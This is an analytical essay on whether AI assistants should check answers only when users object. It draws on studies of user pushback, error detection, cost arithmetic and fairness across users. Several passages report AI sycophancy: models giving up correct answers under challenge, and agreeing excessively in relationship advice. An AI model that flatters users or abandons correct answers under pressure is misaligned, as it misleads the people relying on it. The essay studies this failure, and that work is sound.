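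Sonnet's recalculation was a second look rather than a check, and it worked because each puzzle contained everything needed to solve it. A second look could also catch a miscounted day in Anna's deadline. But if the model had learned the wrong rule about when the three months begin, it could recount carefully and still arrive at 23 March.

The arithmetic results cover only six models and one family of puzzles, and they come from scripted messages. For real users, the best evidence here is Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which began with a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026. Anthropic kept about 639,000 from unique users and found roughly 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automated grader found sycophancy in 18% of these conversations when the user pushed back and 9% when the user did not.

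Users pushed back more often in relationship conversations than on other topics (21% against an average of 15%), and sycophancy was also more common there (25% against 9% overall). This can explain only a little of the 9-percentage-point difference in sycophancy between conversations with and without pushback. If pushback had no effect within relationship conversations or within the rest, the mix of topics alone would produce a difference of only about 1 percentage point.

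The grading criteria may explain more of it. They included whether Claude kept its position when challenged, and Claude can fail that test only if somebody challenges it. Pushback may also be more common in long or one-sided conversations, where Claude has more opportunities to flatter. A search couldn't confirm most of this advice, so the 18% is not the share of right answers that Claude gave up. The study supports the narrower claim that challenges and excessive agreement often occur together in real use.

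Anthropic used the patterns it found to train newer models, then tested them by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, although Anthropic could not tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data. Developers can probably make models steadier under pressure, but a steadier model will also keep some wrong answers unless it has a way to identify them.

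### When the assistant receives evidence

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the user's objection from any answer that came with it. In the main test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right and 81 wrong. When the user said an answer was wrong without offering an alternative, the model corrected 12 errors but lost 71 right answers. At those rates, about 80% of challenged answers would have to be wrong before the model corrected more answers than it lost.

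The model corrected 57 errors when the user stated the correct answer without any accusation, and gave up 77 correct answers when the user stated a plausible wrong one. It therefore adopted 70% of the correct suggestions and 65% of the wrong ones. A user's suggestion gives a model like this a specific answer to adopt, but the model is only slightly more likely to adopt it if it is correct.

Asking the model to answer again corrected none of the 81 errors the first time, and repeating the request up to the fifth turn corrected only two. Asking the question in a new chat corrected none, and neither did giving the model the option to abstain. With that option, the model abstained on 94% of these errors, but also on 62% of the questions it had answered correctly. In later tests on four models, with criteria fixed in advance, every approach that withheld the correct answer corrected fewer than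 15% of such errors under the main scoring method.

Tran then gave the models a sentence retrieved from documents about each question. The models corrected between 67% and 76% of their persistent errors when the sentence contained the correct answer, but at most 12% (or 16% under another way of scoring) when it did not. Irrelevant sentences also led the models to change between 22% and 70% of their previously right answers to wrong ones, depending on the model. A challenge that leads the assistant to consult an irrelevant page can therefore be worse than one it ignores, unless the assistant recognises that the page does not settle the question.

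These were open models with up to 32 billion parameters, most of them much smaller. They answered in a few words and were not told to reason step by step, so their results are a poor guide to how often a leading model gives in to a user's challenge. But Bronder found the same dependence on evidence in his tasks with a missing table value, where no user applies pressure.

Qwen3-32B, a larger model, called the tool in 469 of its 512 first responses. In 33 others it committed to an answer that the visible data did not support, although the instructions prohibited guessing. Bronder rebuilt the exact state of each of those 33 conversations and continued it three times, with tool responses that differed by a single character:

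- When the fetched value showed that the answer was not justified, the model withdrew it in all 33 cases.
- When the value supported the answer, the model kept it in all 33.
- When the response had the same form but supplied no value, the model changed none of the 33.

The character was a code whose meaning Bronder varied between prompts, so the model could not succeed by retracting whenever it saw a particular letter. With 33 cases, the true repair rate could be as low as 91%, and the rate for the empty response could be as high as 9%. The comparison still isolates the effect of evidence unusually well, because the model had another turn in every case and only the content of the response changed.

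Bronder also tested the automatic checking rule described earlier. In 64 cases that needed the missing value, the model gave 21 unsupported answers, of which 10 were wrong and 11 were right by luck. The rule added 21 tool calls, corrected the 10 wrong answers and left the 11 lucky ones unchanged, which raised the number of right answers from 54 to 64. In 32 further cases where the model already had the information it needed, every answer stayed correct.

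About two calls per correction compares well with the five challenged answers per error in the example at the start of this section. But Bronder designed the tasks so that an unsupported guess would be right about half the time, which largely determines the ratio of calls to corrections. The tasks come from two artificial families, and every correction withdrew a definite answer. None supplied one where the model had wrongly declined to answer. Bronder also did not measure how often the rule would trigger unnecessary checks in ordinary use. A second model, Gemma 4, called the tool in all 512 of its first responses and so never made an unsupported claim, which means that a deployer using it on those tasks would gain nothing from the rule.

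A user's challenge is a good reason to look for evidence but, by itself, a weak reason to change the answer. When Anna asks whether she really has until 23 March, the assistant should open the legislation. If she proposes 13 March instead, it should check that date against the same source, just as it would check a wrong date from someone else. If it cannot look up the rule, it should neither switch to another date nor insist on 23 March. It should tell her that it has not confirmed the date and refer her to an adviser, because a 20% chance of error is too high for a claim of this size.

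## Errors that nobody challenges

Ben did not challenge the date, so an assistant that checks only when challenged would not open the legislation, and the error would remain however good its check was. The argument against relying on challenges has two premises. First, the policy corrects an error only if the user challenges the answer and the check then finds and fixes the mistake, so it corrects a share h × d of all errors. Second, users leave many wrong answers unchallenged, so h is well below 1. If both are true, most errors can remain even when the check is very good.

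The first premise follows from arithmetic. In the earlier example, 60 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and users challenge a fraction h = 0.38 of those, or about 23. Checking these 23 with a detection rate of 0.8 corrects about 18. About 42 errors (70%) remain, 37 because nobody challenged them and 5 because the check failed. Checking all 1,000 answers would leave 12 of the original errors, but with a false correction rate of 1% it would also make about 9 right answers wrong.

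| Share of wrong answers that users challenge (h) | Errors left if d = 0.8 | Errors left if the check is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 95% |
| 38% | 70% | 62% |
| 63% | 50% | 37% |
| 90% | 28% | 10% |

A check may work better on challenged errors than on others, because some challenges point to the evidence. But d cannot exceed 1, so the policy can correct at most a share h of the errors.

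A challenge can be excellent evidence of an error even if users challenge few wrong answers. If users challenge 5% of wrong answers and 0.1% of right ones, a challenge raises the probability of error from 6% to 76%, but checking only challenged answers corrects just 4% of the errors. The absence of a challenge is weak evidence that an answer is right. If users challenge 38% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones (h = 0.38, f = 0.10), an unchallenged answer still has a 4.2% chance of being wrong, compared with 6% before the user responds. The $0.05 check from the earlier examples would be worth running on such an answer whenever the stakes exceed about $2.10.

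An uncorrected error does not always cause harm. A user may notice it and say nothing, or find the right answer elsewhere. The harm from the 70% of errors that the policy leaves uncorrected therefore depends on how many of them users believe.

### How often users notice a mistake

The figure of 0.38 comes from the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, in which 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or finding an apartment. Each person saw three answers, two of which broke a requirement in a brief that stayed on the screen. In one scenario, a smart lock had to be installed within a week, but the faulty answer proposed one that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants then marked any part they wanted changed and wrote what they would ask the assistant.

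People named the planted mistake in 38% of the faulty answers. When the assistant had first asked two clarifying questions about their preferences, they named it in 30%, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was clearer among people who had answered such questions, who named 23% of the mistakes in parts of the plan the assistant had asked about and 37% of those in the part it had not. People may feel that a topic is settled once the assistant has consulted them on it.

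Only about 1% of answers drew a complaint about a violation that did not exist. Complaints were therefore good evidence of an error, but participants made too few of them.

Some participants noticed a mistake without reporting it. When the researchers later explained each mistake, participants who had not answered clarifying questions said they had noticed it in 50% of the faulty answers, although hindsight may have inflated that figure. Across both groups, participants still accepted the faulty paragraph in 24% of the cases where they said they had noticed the mistake.

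The experiment made mistakes easier to catch than they are in an ordinary chat. Participants saw the requirements next to the answer, were told to compare the two, and had a form for requesting changes. But they didn't have to live in the apartment, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. Their own accounts of their habits are not a very reliable guide, since 143 of the 180 said they always or often compare options and check details when they use AI.

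The kind of mistake may matter more than any of this. In a pilot, Zheng and colleagues showed 21 people one answer that broke a stated requirement and another that contradicted its own source. Six people identified the broken requirement, but only one identified the factual error, so the researchers left factual errors out of the main study. Ben's wrong date is closer to the factual error, because he would have needed a source to see it. If users challenge 1 in 21 such errors, checking only when challenged corrects about 4% of them. The sample is small, and the true rate could be as high as about 24%, but even then four in five errors would go uncorrected.

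In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied factual errors with a larger group. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question and was wrong half the time. Participants could use a web search button or any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

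People were not detectably more likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Habit mattered far more, with 82 participants visiting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. In the previous section's terms, looking something up was like a challenge with h equal to f, which carries no information about the answer. But looking up an answer is not the same as challenging it, and some people would object only after finding a conflicting source.

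When the chatbot was wrong, participants who trusted chatbots more were more likely to agree with it and less likely to choose the right answer. So were participants who felt familiar with the topic. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot did better when it was wrong but worse when it was right, so they seem to have been suspicious in general rather than good at spotting errors. These are correlations, and the questions were unusually difficult because the researchers chose ones on which online sources conflict or a detail of the wording is easy to miss.

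Users may scrutinize work even less when it looks finished. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January. In about one conversation in eight, Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users in those conversations gave more direction and were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

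These differences are modest, and Anthropic warns that it cannot see what people do outside the chat, where they may run a program or show a draft to a colleague. People may also request artifacts for tasks where facts matter less, such as web page design. Checking outside the chat protects the user, but it prompts the assistant to check its answer only if she comes back and reports the problem. She will often come back if a program crashes, but a letter with the wrong tribunal deadline looks fine until the tribunal rejects the claim. The sample also includes only conversations with several exchanges, so it leaves out people who took the first answer and left.

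### Whether high stakes make users more watchful

A defender of challenge-triggered checking could accept all of this and reply that users save their attention for answers that matter. If they challenged nearly every serious error, the errors they missed would do little harm. But with a detection rate of 0.8, users would have to challenge 94% of serious errors to reduce the share that survives to a quarter.

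The largest relevant study, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), comes mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The researchers asked 2,302 people in the UK to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the model's advice.

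Luettgau and colleagues used automated graders to estimate how consequential the advice was, how hard it would be to reverse and how much time it would take, then combined these into one measure of stakes. They found no difference in how often people followed low-stakes and high-stakes advice, and more than 60% followed it even when the stakes were high. People with the most severe problems followed advice least often, but 62% of them still did. The researchers also did not find that people who engaged more with the model, by writing more messages and raising more questions and objections, were less likely to follow its advice.

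This casts doubt on the idea that people automatically become more cautious about following advice as the stakes rise, but the study did not measure whether they catch errors. A filter removed potentially harmful advice before participants saw it, and following good advice on a serious matter is sensible. The researchers also did not assign the stakes at random, most of the problems were fairly minor, and participants reported their own behaviour.

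The University of California, Merced's *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* describes a more extreme case, a simulation in which a wrong choice could kill innocent people. Participants' first choices were right about 70% of the time. After a robot gave them unreliable advice, their final choices were right only about 50% of the time. Interviews and survey answers indicated that they took the decisions seriously. The study had no comparable group making trivial choices, so it cannot show whether taking the decisions seriously helped, but doing so clearly did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

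Some evidence supports the defender's view. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when checking it became more worthwhile. Higher stakes may well lead people to put more effort into checking, but that helps only if they know what to check. Ben had good reason to care about his deadline, and would presumably have looked it up if he had suspected it was wrong.

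### Users who cannot see the error

Participants in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues had everything they needed on the screen, but people often ask an assistant a question because they do not know the answer. Ben had nothing to compare with 23 March, and that date looks as plausible as 13 March to someone who does not know how conciliation affects the time limit. A second reader does not always catch a mistake either, and Murray's manager let the same one pass.

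The users best placed to spot an error are often those who needed the assistant least. Someone planning a dinner knows her own budget and will probably notice a restaurant that exceeds it, but someone asking about an unfamiliar law, illness or machine usually lacks the knowledge to notice a mistake. Checking answers only when users challenge them therefore works worst on the questions for which people most depend on the answer.

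Automated tasks make this worse, because the individual steps may go unread. Suppose Ben asks an assistant to prepare his whole claim. The assistant works out the deadline, adds it to his calendar, plans the work around it and drafts the forms. Ben sees the finished documents and a reminder to file by 23 March. He can challenge the final result, but nobody reads the calculation that contains the mistake, so h for that step is close to zero.

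Longer tasks also have more chances for error. If each of 20 steps has an independent 2% chance of going wrong, about a third of tasks will contain at least one mistake. Some mistakes are obvious immediately, such as a program that fails to run, but others go unnoticed until the damage is done. An agent that ships a valuable item to an old address, as in the delivery example from Wang and colleagues, can complete every remaining step without difficulty.

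### Whether better explanations would help

Showing users the assistant's reasoning might help them catch errors they would miss in a bare answer, but one small study found no sign that it does. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 19 students who had passed a screening test. The students saw a model's answers to competition mathematics problems, half with an explanation and half without. They judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without an explanation and 80.9% with one. The study had too few people to show that explanations do harm.

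For larger tests, the researchers used three AI models as judges and designed a score that cannot reward blind trust. If 90% of answers are right, someone who accepts everything is correct 90% of the time but catches no errors. The score therefore divides the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether a judge could tell from the answer alone. It then averages the share that judges assess correctly with the explanation in each group:

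v = ¼ × (v<sub>wrong, missed</sub> + v<sub>wrong, caught</sub> + v<sub>right, rejected</sub> + v<sub>right, accepted</sub>)

"Missed", "caught", "rejected" and "accepted" describe the verdict the judge gave without the explanation. A judge who accepts every answer scores 0 on both groups of wrong answers and 1 on both groups of right ones, for an average of 0.5, the same as guessing.

Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to have the lowest scores, and the gap came mainly from their wrong answers. Training can also make errors harder to catch. In one small model, Tulu 3.1, judges given the explanations caught 72% of the "missed" errors on school arithmetic at one stage of training, but 60% after further training on which responses raters preferred. The researchers suggest that this training makes explanations for wrong answers more fluent and so removes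 clues to the mistake. If that is right, h could fall even as assistants improve and make fewer errors overall.

Changing how answers were presented did not reliably help. Zhu and colleagues tried numbered steps, more formal wording and simpler language. They also reworded the answers a model was least confident in to sound unsure, but the models' confidence was often a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

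Adding information to the explanations helped judges catch more errors. On factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim in the explanation, which was then rewritten to flag the claims the stronger model could not confirm. For Llama 3.1, another small model, this raised the share of "missed" errors that judges caught on one general-knowledge test from 29% to 51%. In mathematics, comparing an explanation with other answers to the same problem also helped.

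These results are only indirect evidence about human users, because the AI judges agreed moderately with the students. Still, they suggest a problem with relying on explanations to make challenge-triggered checking work. The improvement on factual questions came from testing the claims before the user saw them, which is the work the policy was meant to avoid. Once testing has shown that a claim is doubtful, the deployer would do better to have the assistant correct it than to hope that the user reads the warning.

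The case for links to sources is stronger. Zheng and colleagues cite research in which sources helped users reject wrong answers, whereas explanations made users rely more on the model. But users have to open the links, and in the study by Yazan and colleagues, links from the chatbot's answers accounted for only about 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited.

### Waiting for complaints

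Governments face a similar choice when they enforce rules. A labour inspectorate can wait for workers to report employers who underpay them, or it can inspect workplaces that nobody has complained about. Political scientists call the first approach a "fire alarm" and the second a "police patrol". Waiting for complaints is cheaper, and it directs inspectors to cases that somebody cares about. Checking an AI assistant's answers when users challenge them has the same advantages.

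Relying on users to challenge wrong answers has the same weakness as relying on workers to report labor violations. A worker who does not know that she is entitled to overtime pay will not complain about losing it, so a workplace with no complaints may have an honest employer or workers who do not know their rights. Similarly, a deployer that sees few challenges to the legal deadlines its assistant gives needs spot checks to find out whether the dates are right or users are unable to judge them.

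The comparison fails in several ways, some of which favour the assistant's users. A worker may lose her job for complaining, while Anna risked nothing by typing "are you sure?". But a worker sees her payslips every month and can compare them with her colleagues', whereas Ben saw a single date once. An inspection also takes up a trained official's time, so waiting for complaints can save a lot of money, while skipping a check on a tribunal date might save five cents.

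The most important difference is that a fire alarm can protect everyone in the building, while Anna's challenge corrected only her own date. An inspector who follows up one worker's complaint can examine the whole payroll and recover money for people who never complained. A deployer could come closer to this by rechecking an answer wherever the assistant has given it when one user's challenge is justified. If five users receive the same wrong answer and each has an independent 38% chance of challenging it, the chance that at least one does is about 91%.

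That calculation is optimistic for errors like Ben's. If each user has only a 5% chance of challenging the answer, the chance that at least one of five users does so is 23%, and it takes about 45 users to reach 90%. Users who share the same misunderstanding of the rule may never challenge it. Even after Anna's challenge, the deployer would have to reach Ben in time.

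## Who gains when only objections are checked

When a deployer checks only the answers that users challenge, the corrections go to people who object, like Anna, and not to people who don't, like Ben. This matters even if the total number of errors corrected is satisfactory.

### The same price for different accuracy

Suppose two users pay the same subscription and each ask 1,000 questions, and the assistant gets 60 of each user's questions wrong. One user objects often, challenging 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. The other rarely objects, challenging 10% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones. As in the earlier examples, a check costs $0.05, corrects 80% of wrong answers and makes 1% of right ones wrong.

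| | Frequent objector | Quiet user |
|---|---|---|
| Answers checked | 224 | 25 |
| Cost of the checks | $11.20 | $1.24 |
| Wrong answers that remain | 33 | 55 |

The quiet user gets a less accurate assistant for the same money, and part of her subscription pays for the other user's checks.

Spreading the same 249 checks at random across both users' answers would barely help the quiet user, because most would land on answers that were already right. Both users would end up with about 55 wrong answers, and the frequent objector would have 22 fewer right answers. The strength of the complaint about unequal accuracy therefore depends on whether the deployer has a better way to choose which answers to check. The complaint is strong for tribunal deadlines, where the deployer can tell from the question alone that a check is worth running. It is weaker where a user's objection is the only clue that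 something is wrong.

Real conversations differ a great deal in how often users object. Biswas and Lin collected 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, from 98,007 conversations. Some conversations had been shared publicly, and others came from ChatGPT users who had agreed to let researchers see them. A language model labelled each reply. In 368,644 pairs, the user engaged with a checkable claim or recommendation, and 28.7% of those replies were objections, meaning that they asked for support or disputed the answer. Among the 18,847 conversations with at least five replies that engaged with something checkable, the top tenth had objection rates of at least 70.63%. Chance alone can't explain this, because fewer than 3% of these conversations would reach that rate if every reply had the same 28.7% chance of being an objection.

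However, Biswas and Lin measured conversations rather than people, and the same person may dispute everything in one chat and accept everything in the next. Subject also matters. Of the conversations that opened with a request for technical help, 14.0% were in the top tenth, compared with 5.2% of those about writing. But subject is only part of the explanation. Differences between conversations accounted for about 21% of the variation in whether users objected, and for 18% after Biswas and Lin adjusted for topic, model, length and several other factors.

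The labels also don't show whether the user was right. Some users may object often because the assistant keeps making mistakes, in which case the policy would lead to checks where they are needed. The data include only answers that received a reply, so users must challenge less than 28.7% of all answers.

### Students and patients

Universities and insurers have corrected decisions on request for much longer than AI assistants have, so their records say more about which people ask.

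Li and Zafar (2023), in *Ask and You Shall Receive?*, found in the administrative records of a large American public university that male students were 18.6% more likely than female students to receive a favourable grade change from an instructor. In surveys, men also reported more requests for regrades, a difference in how often students asked rather than whether they had ever asked. In the paper's experiment, which used real money, men were willing to pay more than women for the chance to ask.

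The 18.6% is a relative difference between men and women, not the share of men who had a grade raised. A favourable change doesn't prove that the first grade was wrong, because an instructor may give in to a persistent student. The study does show that a correction process open to everyone can benefit one group more because its members ask more often. The same gap may not exist among users of AI assistants, whom Li and Zafar did not study.

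Health insurance shows how few people might use such a process. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the American health policy research organisation KFF, covers plans sold through HealthCare.gov, the US federal insurance website. Insurers denied about 85 million claims for care within their networks, and patients appealed at least 262,982 of them, or roughly 3 in 1,000. Insurers kept their original decision in 66% of appeals, up from 56% the year before, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023*.

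People presumably appeal when they think they have a good case, so we can't conclude that a third of all those denials were wrong. Many denials have routine explanations, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and some patients later get the money through a new claim. The figures also leave out who appeals.

Some people may stay silent because they don't know they can object. Patients who lose an appeal to their insurer may have a right to an independent review, but in a 2023 KFF survey only 40% of consumers thought they had such a right. The figure was 34% among people with Marketplace plans and 58% among those on Medicare, the public programme mainly for older people. Users of an assistant could be similarly unaware of their options. If the assistant searches the legislation when a user asks "are you sure?" but not when the user says "thanks", the policy favours users who know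 this. A deployer that never tells users about it makes that advantage larger than it needs to be.

### When objecting becomes a habit

Telling all users how the policy works creates a different problem. Once they know that the assistant checks an answer only when someone objects, they have good reason to object to every answer.

If 6% of answers are wrong, running the usual check on 1,000 of them produces about 39 more right answers. A check is therefore worth about 4 cents to a user for every dollar that a right answer is worth to her. If she values the effort of typing "are you sure?" and waiting at 2 cents, she benefits from objecting whenever a right answer is worth more than about 52 cents to her. But the check costs the deployer 5 cents, so it is worth running only when a right answer is worth more than about $1.30. When a right answer is worth between 52 cents and $1.30, she requests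 checks that cost more than they are worth, because the deployer pays for them.

Above $1.30, her habit does no harm, because the deployer should have checked those answers anyway. She is manually triggering a check that could have run before she saw the answer.

When users habitually challenge every answer, a challenge does give the deployer weaker evidence that the answer is wrong. The next table uses the earlier example, in which users challenge 38% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and shows the effect as more users learn to challenge everything while the rest behave as before.

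| Users who challenge everything | Challenges per 1,000 answers | Chance that a challenged answer is wrong | Checks per corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 117 | 19.5% | 6 |
| A quarter | 338 | 9.5% | 13 |
| Half | 558 | 7.4% | 17 |
| All | 1,000 | 6% | 21 |

A deployer with unlimited money would still correct more errors at each step down the table and would end up checking every answer, though later than necessary. A deployer with a fixed budget is worse off. If it can afford 117 checks per 1,000 answers and half its users now challenge everything, it can check only about one challenge in five. If it chooses among them at random, the same money corrects about 7 errors instead of 18.

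Most of the loss falls on users who haven't changed their behaviour. The policy corrected about 30% of the wrong answers they received before other users learned to object routinely. It now corrects about 6%, because their occasional, well-founded objections compete for checks with a much larger number of routine ones. These users would also do better if they objected to every answer.

No study described here tested whether users learn this, but Biswas and Lin offer a hint that they don't learn it quickly. Users who had disputed one answer disputed the next one 34.6% of the time, compared with 10.1% of users who had accepted it. About three quarters of this gap remained when Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of the replies within each conversation, so most of it comes from some conversations containing more disputes throughout. This is weak evidence about a policy that rewards objections,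 since they did not record whether an objection led to a check. Users could also learn from one conversation to the next, which their analysis would miss.

The deployer can counter this by giving less weight to objections from users who always object. It could also charge a small fee or limit the number of checks per day, so that people save their objections for answers they doubt. But a fee would favour users who are more willing to pay, whether or not the answer is wrong. In Li and Zafar's experiment, men were willing to pay more than women to ask for a regrade. A daily limit avoids charging money, but users still have to guess which answers need checking.

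### Errors that people are glad to hear

The assistant gave Ben a deadline that was ten days too late, and he had no motive to question it. If it had wrongly told him that his deadline had already passed, he would probably have asked whether it was sure, and the check would have saved his claim.

Suppose an assistant makes 100 errors, 50 of them welcome to the user and 50 unwelcome. Users challenge 5% of the welcome errors and 60% of the unwelcome ones, and every challenge leads to a check that corrects the error. This leaves 47.5 welcome errors and 20 unwelcome ones, so the welcome share rises from 50% to about 70%. Checking only when users object has made the assistant both more accurate and more flattering, even though the model has no bias towards pleasing anyone.

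Those challenge rates are invented, but psychologists have long known that people are harder on conclusions they dislike. The standard reference is a 1992 paper by Peter Ditto and David Lopez, "Motivated Skepticism". Decision Science News describes one of their experiments, in which people turned over cards to learn about a student. Those who liked him kept looking for information that would let them say something nice about him, while those who disliked him stopped after a few cards. Both groups could have turned over more, but what they hoped to find determined when they stopped. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* extends the idea to politics, and begins by acknowledging that scientists also accept results that fit their hypothesis and pick apart those that don't.

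A user who has good grounds for a belief should question an answer more closely when it contradicts that belief than when it agrees. Even so, the errors that survive are just as skewed toward what she already thought, because an answer that wrongly confirms her belief gives her no reason to look again.

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, measured something close to this in real conversations with ChatGPT. The study compares 855 replies that clearly contradicted a position the user had stated with 922 that endorsed one. Users pushed back after 20.5% of the contradictions and 8.2% of the endorsements. One user had argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, because the fall takes forever while the black hole evaporates in a finite time. The assistant agreed with this claim, which an AI judge rated incorrect, and the user just restated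 the argument instead of objecting.

Where the judge considered the assistant's position wrong, users pushed back after 23.8% of contradictions and 12.2% of endorsements. With those rates in place of the invented ones, a perfect check would leave about 38 unwelcome errors and 44 welcome ones, so the welcome share would rise only from 50% to about 54%. The real skew may be larger, because the AI model that identified pushback caught only about 45% of a separate collection of disagreements. If it missed the same proportion of pushback in both groups here, the welcome share would be about 61%, still well short of the 70% in the invented example.

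These figures are rough. The split by correctness was added later and relied on AI judgements, and the data leave out users who never replied. Agreeing with someone's stated position is also not quite the same as telling her what she hopes to hear. For example, she may believe she has missed the deadline for a claim and be delighted to learn that she hasn't.

The same data also cast doubt on whether a challenge is good evidence of an error. When the assistant contradicted users, they pushed back 19.3% of the time if the judge thought it was right and 23.8% if the judge thought it was wrong. A challenge that is only 1.2 times as likely after an error raises the error probability from 6% to about 7%, far less than the 19.5% in the earlier example. After endorsements, users pushed back 7.2% of the time when the assistant was right and about 1.7 times as often when it was wrong. A user who questions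 an answer in her favour may therefore deserve more attention than one who questions an answer against her. The samples are too small to settle this, and when a second AI model judged some of the contradictions, pushback was almost twice as common after errors.

Huang's results are a reason not to estimate challenge rates with simulated users, which are language models that play the part of a person. A simulated user built on GPT-6 Luna pushed back after 27.1% of contradictions and the same share of endorsements, so it showed no overall tendency to spare welcome answers. It reacted mostly to whether the assistant was right, and disputed 58% of the endorsements that the judge rated incorrect, while real users disputed 12%. A deployer that relied on it would wrongly conclude that users catch most welcome errors. Simulated users based on two larger Claude models responded to disagreement more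 like real people did, but they objected far more often overall.

The skew gets worse if the assistant backs down without checking, because it may replace a correct answer the user dislikes with a wrong one she prefers. The skew also matters more when someone else bears the loss. Suppose a landlord asks how much of a tenant's deposit he can keep, and the assistant names too high a figure. The landlord has no reason to question it, and the tenant isn't there to object. If the figure is too low, the landlord may well object and have it corrected. Over many conversations, the remaining errors would move money from tenants to landlords.

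### When it is fair to leave it to users

One defence of checking answers only when users object is that anyone can object in a few words. Those who do may have more at stake, or may know something that makes the answer doubtful. If so, the extra checks go to the people they help most, and users who don't object lose little that they care about.

Checking answers only when the user objects works well for someone fixing a computer program. She can come back with an error message that helps the assistant find the fault, and she has little reason to want to be told that a broken program works. This approach also works for a film recommendation, because the user is the best judge of her own taste, a bad suggestion wastes an evening at most, and nobody else suffers if she doesn't object. A deployer could reasonably wait for objections in both cases.

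The case for checking only the answers that users object to is weaker when users differ in knowledge. An expert's objections are better evidence of a mistake, so a deployer that wants the most corrections per dollar should favour experts. But a deployer that wants to prevent the most harm may have to favour beginners, who depend more on the answers and are less likely to question them.

Higher stakes justify the unequal treatment only if people object because they have more at stake. Ben had as much to lose as Anna. People also differ in confidence, in habit and in whether they know that an objection triggers a check. These differences have nothing to do with the value of a tribunal claim, and the insurance and regrade figures suggest that they can be large.

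Most people may not object to an answer, even if objecting takes little effort. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings on chatbot replies that a system had flagged as risky. With the warnings visible, 6.2% of users' next messages challenged or corrected the chatbot, up from 2.4%. Most people carried on with their task or changed the subject. The overall increase in scrutiny, which also counted requests for sources and fact-checking, was not statistically significant across participants. The rise from 2.4% to 6.2% is also uncertain because the AI model that labelled the messages agreed with human reviewers on the exact type of message only 60% of the time.

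A deployer could make the defence more convincing by putting a "check this" button beside each answer. Users would know the option exists, and would not have to word an objection or feel rude for making one. They could also use the button to signal that an answer matters, even if they see nothing wrong with it. Some would press it every time, so the deployer would still need a limit. The button would help less with errors that users welcome, since they have little reason to check an answer they like.

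## Judging what is at stake in an answer

A "check this" button lets users show which answers matter to them. Many users never press it, so the deployer has to estimate the stakes for them. The stakes, L, are the loss from relying on a wrong answer.

The harm a wrong answer can do depends on how the answer will be used. A novelist writing a hospital scene and a father whose four-year-old has a fever might both ask how much paracetamol a nurse would give a child of that age. The assistant is equally likely to get the dose wrong for both, but a mistake could seriously harm the father's child, while the novelist risks only a reader's complaint. Similarly, someone who asks when the first child labour law passed may want the year for a pub quiz or for a court filing, where a mistake could damage someone's case.

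The stakes depend on what someone will do with the answer, so they can differ even when the question is worded the same way.

### Things that resemble stakes

The stakes of a question don't depend on how hard it is. A mistake in a very hard chess problem does no harm, whereas a mistake about Ben's deadline could, even though working it out takes only one rule and some counting. Difficulty affects the decision to check through the probability of error, p. A deployer that marks questions as high-stakes because they are hard, and then multiplies by p, counts the difficulty twice.

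A topic can also be sensitive, and call for tact, without the stakes being high. Whether a couple should marry in church may be a delicate question even if no factual error in the answer could do them much harm. Wheel nuts are not a sensitive topic, but a wheel can come off if the assistant gets the tightening figure wrong. The user's tone is a poor guide to the stakes too. A student may plead for help with the margins of an essay, while Ben, who had more at stake, asked for his date calmly and said thank you.

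Suppose Ben had a 40% chance of winning $10,000. Missing the deadline then costs him about $4,000 on average. If a solicitor reads his papers before he files and would catch four wrong dates out of five, the deployer should set L at about $800. Mistakes also differ in severity. A dose with a misplaced decimal point is far worse than one that is slightly off, so L is an average over the mistakes the assistant is likely to make.

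The estimate of the stakes can be rough, like the estimate of p. In the first example, the $0.05 check was worth running if a mistake would cost more than about $0.70, and Ben's claim is well above that threshold whether a mistake would cost $800 or $4,000. For most answers, the deployer only needs to know whether a mistake would cost cents, tens of dollars or thousands. It needs a more precise estimate when the cost is near a threshold, including the much higher one above which the assistant should abstain.

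### What the assistant can see

Several circumstances raise the stakes, and the assistant can usually observe only part of each.

| What raises the stakes | What the assistant can observe | What it has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| The user can't undo the result | She mentions a deadline, a dose, a payment or a signature | Whether she will act before she learns of the mistake, and whether she could get an extension or a refund |
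| Someone else bears the loss | She mentions a child, a tenant or a patient | Whether the answer affects people she hasn't mentioned |
| Many people will read the answer | She asks for a leaflet, a web page or a public notice | How many people will read it and act on it |
| Nobody will review it | She says that a solicitor will read it, or that she is about to send it | Whether the review will happen, and whether the reviewer would spot the error |
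| The assistant acts on the answer itself | The tool it is about to use and the details it will enter | What depends on that file, order or payment |

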